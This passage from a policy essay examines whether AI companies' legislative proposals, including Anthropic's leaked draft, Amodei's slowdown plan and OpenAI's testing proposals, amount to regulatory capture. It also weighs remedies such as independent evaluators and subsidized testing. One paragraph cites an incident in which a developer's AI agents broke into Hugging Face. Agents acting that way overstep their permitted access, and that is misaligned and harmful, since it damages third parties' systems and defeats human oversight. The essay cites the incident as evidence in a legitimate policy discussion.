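Cimino had said that the leaked draft left out Amodei's newest ideas, on slowing AI development, because Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September. He opposed a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

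These proposals went well beyond the October draft, which let a court block only a model's release or use. The wait would also cost Anthropic far more than any audit. The company was spending about $40 billion a year on computing, or $110 million a day. If the wait wasted 1 percent of that spending for 90 days, it would cost about $100 million, roughly 70 times The Future Society's estimate for a whole compliance program.

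Whether the wait would raise rivals' costs depends on how Congress defines "much stronger". If Congress compared each model with the strongest in the world, only the leaders would have to wait, and their rivals could catch up. If it compared each model with the same developer's previous one, a newcomer improving in large steps would wait repeatedly, while a leader improving in small steps might never have to. The same wording could therefore erode Anthropic's lead or help preserve it. Foreign developers outside the law's reach would gain under either definition.

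Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Their support is compatible with a sincere fear of an uncontrolled race, since each company would find it easier to slow down if the others had to as well, but also with a wish to preserve the current ranking. Whether they support particular clauses that would delay their own models will be a harder test, because endorsing a slowdown in general commits them to little.

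Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Two months earlier he had called fear of AI "a panic" and said safety was up to developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). His charge fits the leaked draft's compute threshold better than it fits the November plan, because the plan's costliest new duty would fall on companies whose models can already help build their successors, and few start-ups have such a model.

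Democrats won both houses of Congress in that month's elections and will take control in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, from the law firm WilmerHale, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

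The change may also alter the bargain over preemption. When Republicans controlled the House, Obernolte needed a Democrat for his bill, and he offered federal safety rules in exchange for limits on the states. Democratic leaders will be able to bring a bill to a vote without those limits. A developer that wants relief from state laws may therefore have to accept stricter federal duties, including a blocking power closer to the one Amodei asked for in June than to the one in Anthropic's draft. But President Trump could still veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses.

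## How to tell support for safety from barrier-raising

Critics attacked Anthropic's leaked bill for opposite reasons. David Sacks said its compute threshold would subject start-ups to rules that richer laboratories could more easily afford, while safety advocates said it would barely restrain anyone. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive after long being seen as the safety-minded company. Both sets of critics could point to something Anthropic stood to gain, but that alone doesn't prove regulatory capture.

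### Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof

According to Carpenter and Moss, anyone who claims that an industry has captured a rule must do three things. They must say what the public interest is, specifically enough that someone could prove them wrong. They must show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. Finally, they must show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

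"Pump regulation should serve patients" is too vague because it fits almost any rule, while "Regulators should enforce the certificate only if each uncertified pump does more than $18.75 of harm" is specific enough because a critic can measure the harm. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to judge the public interest by costs and benefits or by what voters and their representatives repeatedly decide. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed and the courts have upheld are one workable benchmark. Capture would then mean that industry had pushed an agency away from what the law intended.

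An accusation against KV over Makena would fail the second requirement because the company, despite its obvious financial motive, mostly failed to change the FDA's policy.

The hardest part of proving capture is usually showing that industry caused a change, and accusers often offer a motive instead. Carpenter and Moss respond with a line from a P. D. James novel: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Regulation always moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have since quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer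 expected capture.

### Why accusations about AI companies fall short

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so there is no federal policy that companies could have steered away from the public interest, and no statute to use as a benchmark. At most, a critic can accuse Anthropic or OpenAI of attempting regulatory capture.

California offers a better test, because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the much weaker SB 53 a year later. To prove corrosive capture, someone would have to argue that the public would have been better off with SB 1047, which Newsom disputed, and show that he vetoed it because of the companies' lobbying and not for the reason he gave. The companies did lobby, but it is unclear from public accounts how much difference that made.

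The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board. The board decided which airlines could fly which American routes, and it approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Carpenter and Moss consider it probably the American case closest to meeting their standard, but they still find it hard to prove that the airlines caused its decisions. The comparison is a good reason to worry about an AI licensing agency, but it is not evidence about what any AI company has done.

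*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated in a few firms, and companies know more than their regulators. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the companies that have it for help, and those companies have a stake in the answer. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's theory, but that comparison doesn't establish whether the advocates are wrong about the danger. Birhane and colleagues say their count of 249 instances does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

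Ball doubts that technology companies are the group most likely to seek barriers to competition. He writes that in recent decades they have rarely lobbied for new barriers and have more often exploited existing rules. He expects a central AI regulator to face pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture also allows for capture by groups other than the regulated industry.

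Intent is hard to establish even when a company's own draft leaks. In December 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said his staff had turned the company's framework into legislative text because some congressional offices asked for it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said he had not read the text and the team had gone beyond its task. If so, the draft is poor evidence of what he wanted, though it is still evidence of what Anthropic did, since its representatives pitched the text to lawmakers and its spokesperson at first defended it.

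### Four questions to ask about a request

Officials have to respond to a firm's request for a rule long before anyone could prove regulatory capture. They can learn more from the proposed rule and the firm's conduct than from guessing at its motives.

**Is there independent evidence that uncertified products do harm?** The evidence should come from someone who does not sell a competing product, and it should compare uncertified products with certified ones. The reports of deaths linked to colchicine did not make this comparison.

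**Would the rule impose new costs on the firm asking for it?** A firm gives up very little by asking for a rule that requires what it already does. But accepting new costs does not prove that a firm's concern for safety is sincere. A pump maker can profit from a test that costs it 5 dollars a pump if the same test costs its rival 15 dollars. Officials therefore need to know what the rule would cost both the firm and its rivals.

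A rule that supports safety lets a safe entrant get certified at reasonable cost and speed. Enforcement then removes only unsafe products and firms that refuse to be tested. A low fee is not enough, because a patent, a long queue or a shortage of assessors can still keep a safe product out.

A firm's response to a proposal for a stricter rule is better evidence of its motives than its earlier promises. A firm protecting its past spending on compliance wants the rule to stay at the level it already meets, while a firm worried about the danger should want the rule to change as evidence arrives, though it may have good reasons to oppose a particular change.

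| Case | Independent evidence of harm | New costs for the firm asking | Route for a safe entrant | Later tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makena | No major problems in the FDA's tests of the pharmacies' version | None from the enforcement KV wanted | Closed by seven years of exclusivity | KV: unknown. A later owner fought the withdrawal of approval |
| Laboratory-developed tests | Mixed | Low for most kit makers, which already needed FDA clearance | Unknown, because a court struck down the rule before laboratories had to comply | Unknown. Kit makers asked for easier approval |
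| 2009 tobacco law | Strong for all cigarettes. Unknown whether new brands were worse than old ones | Yes, including the largest share of the fees | Slow. The FDA first authorized new cigarettes in 2013 | Resisted. Philip Morris sued over graphic warnings, and its parent company opposed a menthol ban |
| OpenAI's proposals | Some for frontier models. Unknown whether less-tested rivals are worse | Low in the June blueprint, higher under the audits it later backed | Unknown. The blueprint set no threshold | Promised. Unknown in practice |
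| Anthropic's proposals | The same as for OpenAI | Low in the October draft, high in Amodei's November plan | Unknown. It depends on the money test and the supply of evaluators | Accepted in the June framework, blocked in the October draft |

KV's request comes out worst, and the FDA was right to refuse most of it.

The tobacco law shows the risk of relying on any one answer. Philip Morris accepted real costs, which might suggest good faith, but the same law protected Marlboro. Even if Philip Morris supported the law only to protect its market share, the law could still be worth having because smoking does so much harm.

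For AI, the question about independent evidence has the most awkward answer. The agents in the best-documented incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, belonged to a leading developer that was already testing its models. The incident supports stricter rules for frontier developers, but it only weakly supports the idea that the danger comes mainly from companies without certificates.

OpenAI's willingness to bear costs changed during 2026. In June it agreed to let the government review its models before release under President Trump's voluntary executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). By September it was asking Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluation gates before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A gate would constrain OpenAI only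 if a failed evaluation could stop a release, but its June blueprint had ruled that out. One of its top executives also endorsed a plan for compulsory outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*).

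OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favors "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". It would also require companies that host models or build products on them, as well as users, to secure the systems they control. These duties could close security gaps, but they could also raise costs for companies that host open models and compete with OpenAI. The industry's record is a reason for caution. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, industry expertise had led the federal government's approach to AI safety, but large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, a state bill that proposed binding duties.

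Anthropic's positions are harder to reconcile. In June it urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Its October draft would have displaced those laws without letting federal officials set standards in their place. Its promised revision will be better evidence than either earlier text of whether it accepts stricter rules later.

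### Whether motive matters

Some people think officials should ignore a firm's motive and judge a rule only by its effects. They can point to coalitions with mixed motives that did a lot of good. For example, DuPont expected to profit from substitutes when governments banned ozone-destroying chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering anyway. They can also cite a model by Laufer and colleagues in which strong rules on both the developer and the product company can raise safety and both companies' profits.

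The other side replies that self-interest shapes the details, where companies can build barriers the public never notices. The US government divided the remaining production rights for those chemicals in a way that favored existing producers, and the tobacco law's cutoff date favored existing brands.

The American law on meat inspection supports both arguments. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and Congress responded by requiring federal inspection of meat sold across state lines. The largest packers had reason to want an official stamp, which would help them sell abroad after European governments had banned American pork. But they fought the two provisions of a Senate proposal that would have cost them most, a charge for inspection and a requirement to print dates on canned meat. The final law dropped both, and taxpayers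 paid for inspection, at about $3 million a year.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that company-run evaluations can steer lawmakers toward voluntary standards that the companies control. They point out that OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2024 both called the science of AI evaluation "nascent", and that Anthropic used this as a reason for legislators not to be too prescriptive. They do not claim that the evaluations are useless. An evaluation can find real dangers and still help the company that runs it avoid a binding rule.

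Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Legislators can learn little about the proposals' merits from that reception, because many of the people judging them also have a stake in the outcome.

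People who judge a rule by its effects and people who judge it by its supporters' motives are partly answering different questions. Legislators should decide whether to pass a rule based on its effects, because those are what patients and consumers live with. Motives help legislators decide which clauses to check and which facts a company may have left out. They matter more when nobody can measure the effects in advance, as with most AI rules, because legislators then depend on what companies choose to tell them. But every interested party has a motive, including the venture capitalists who oppose the rules. When a motive looks suspicious, legislators should look for a better clause and keep the existing one if they cannot find any.

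### Who brings the evidence

Federal agencies usually invite public comments before they make a rule, so anyone can submit evidence that a company left out. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied who submits such evidence. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal rules and requests for information related to AI. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

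Companies cited fewer sources than most other organizations. In comments of the same length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as companies did, and government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited 2.1 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Trade associations cited laws and court cases at more than three times the companies' rate, so companies may leave the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

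Tran and colleagues had expected companies to cite their own work more than others do, as earlier research on public health had found. About half of company comments cited the company's own work, a share not reliably different from those of the other groups. Only 38 of 779 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and 13 of the 38 were civil society groups. When companies cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 39 percent for universities. The company figure is based on only 117 citations.

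These results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in public comments. They do not rule out influence through private meetings, and counting citations gives weak and strong sources equal weight. The count also leaves out a company's unpublished test results, which may be the most useful information it has. Agencies could ask any company that requests a rule to submit those results in a form that outside researchers can check.

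Supplying evidence does not guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they referred to comments. They also cite research finding that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have more influence on final rules than other commenters do.

### Rule designs that lower the barrier

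#### Size tiers

Lighter duties for small firms are the simplest remedy, and California's SB 53 already uses them. Their main drawback is that firms may avoid growing. In France, many labor laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and unusually many firms stop at 49. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated in 2016 that these laws cost France about 3.4 percent of its GDP, mostly because wages did not adjust. That figure covers a large body of labor law, so an AI safety rule would cost far less, but it would give firms a similar incentive to stay small.

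Size tiers also miss some hazards. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn’t* notes that a threshold based on training cost can miss a cheap but dangerous model. Legislators could instead base thresholds on how well a model performs on tests of skills such as finding software vulnerabilities, or on its number of commercial users. These measures track danger better but, unlike compute, are unknown until the model exists. Raising duties in several small steps would reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold.

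#### Subsidized testing

The FDA charges small medical device companies a quarter of the standard fee. That comes to about $159,000 for a class III device in 2027. The smallest companies pay nothing for their first application. Larger applicants' fees cover much of the difference. The discount helps a start-up with little cash, but it does not pay for clinical trials, which usually cost far more than the fee.

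A subsidy shifts part of the cost of compliance to taxpayers without reducing it. Suppose the government pays 400 of the 1,200 that the rival's certificate costs in the pump market. With only 800 left to pay, the rival stays in the market, and buyers gain 787.5 from the lower price. But the incumbent loses 1,125, taxpayers lose 400 and the rival keeps only 100, for a combined loss of 637.5 compared with having the incumbent as the only seller. The subsidy is worthwhile only if legislators care more about buyers than about profits, or expect the rival to become cheaper or more inventive.

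#### Equivalent evidence

Regulators can reduce the actual cost by accepting cheaper proof that is just as reliable. In the pump market, if a test costing 400 protected patients as well as the certificate costing 1,200, admitting the rival would produce a combined gain of 162.5.

American generic drugs are the best-known example of letting later companies rely on trials that earlier ones ran. Generic makers have been able to skip the original clinical trials since 1984, and their share of prescriptions has grown from about 19 percent to about 90 percent. The system also invited fraud. In the late 1980s, investigators found that some FDA reviewers had taken payments from generic companies and that one manufacturer had submitted a brand-name drug for testing as its own. The FDA had to spend more on inspections and checks. Congress also had to give the original companies a period of protection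 to preserve their incentive to run trials.

OpenAI asked California to recognize companies that had signed the EU's code of practice, which was a narrow version of this idea. A fairer version would accept any test that meets a published standard, no matter who ran it.

#### Evaluators who do not depend on the developer

In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which tested whether auditors report more accurately when they don't depend on the plants they audit. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings.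 These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Anthropic's June framework suggested a similar system for AI, but its October draft let developers pay the evaluators they chose. The draft required evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny. That requirement would help little if a developer had picked an evaluator unlikely to find such a danger.

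Some researchers would rather have private regulators compete. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments license private regulators and make AI companies buy their services. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later cofounded Anthropic. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that a powerful company would find it harder to collude with a majority of the private regulators in a large market than with a single public one. Based on its model, it also recommends that governments pay regulators routinely and withhold payment when they miss something they should have found, instead of paying them only when they catch a violation.

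The Gujarat evidence is stronger because it comes from real audits, but pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. Few organizations can evaluate frontier models, so random assignment might send a developer an evaluator without the right expertise. A regulator could assign evaluators from a short list of qualified ones, and it would have to charge developers enough to pay for careful work.

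#### Scheduled review

Texas has set expiry dates for most of its state agencies since 1977. Legislators usually review each agency every 12 years, and it closes unless they renew it. They have abolished or merged more than 80 agencies this way. But established firms can lobby at every renewal. In 2019 the legislature failed to renew the board that licenses plumbers. Licensed plumbers protested, and Governor Greg Abbott extended the board by executive order.

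Roll Call reported that the June discussion draft in Congress would have displaced state AI laws for three years. The deadline would have forced legislators to reconsider. An expiry date suits that clause because it limits how long a mistake can last. It works less well for a safety duty, because a company could delay compliance in the hope that the duty would lapse. Congress could instead require regular reviews of the duty and leave it in force until legislators change it.

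#### Publicly funded evidence

Governments can also pay for tests that no company has a reason to run. In 2002, researchers funded mainly by the National Institutes of Health reported that a cheap, decades-old diuretic prevented heart attacks as well as newer, more expensive blood pressure drugs did. Their trial had more than 42,000 participants, took eight years and cost more than $100 million, some of it paid by Pfizer, which sold one of the newer drugs. Doctors changed their prescribing only modestly afterward, partly because no company had much to gain from promoting the old drug.

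Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and more technical expertise in government and civil society. Public money doesn't guarantee independence. Carpenter warned in ProMarket that universities rely on support from both governments and corporations. Carpenter also thought government inspectors general, who have the power to investigate industry influence, were probably too busy to do so. But a government laboratory that tests certified and uncertified products the same way would at least tell officials whether a company's safety claim is true.
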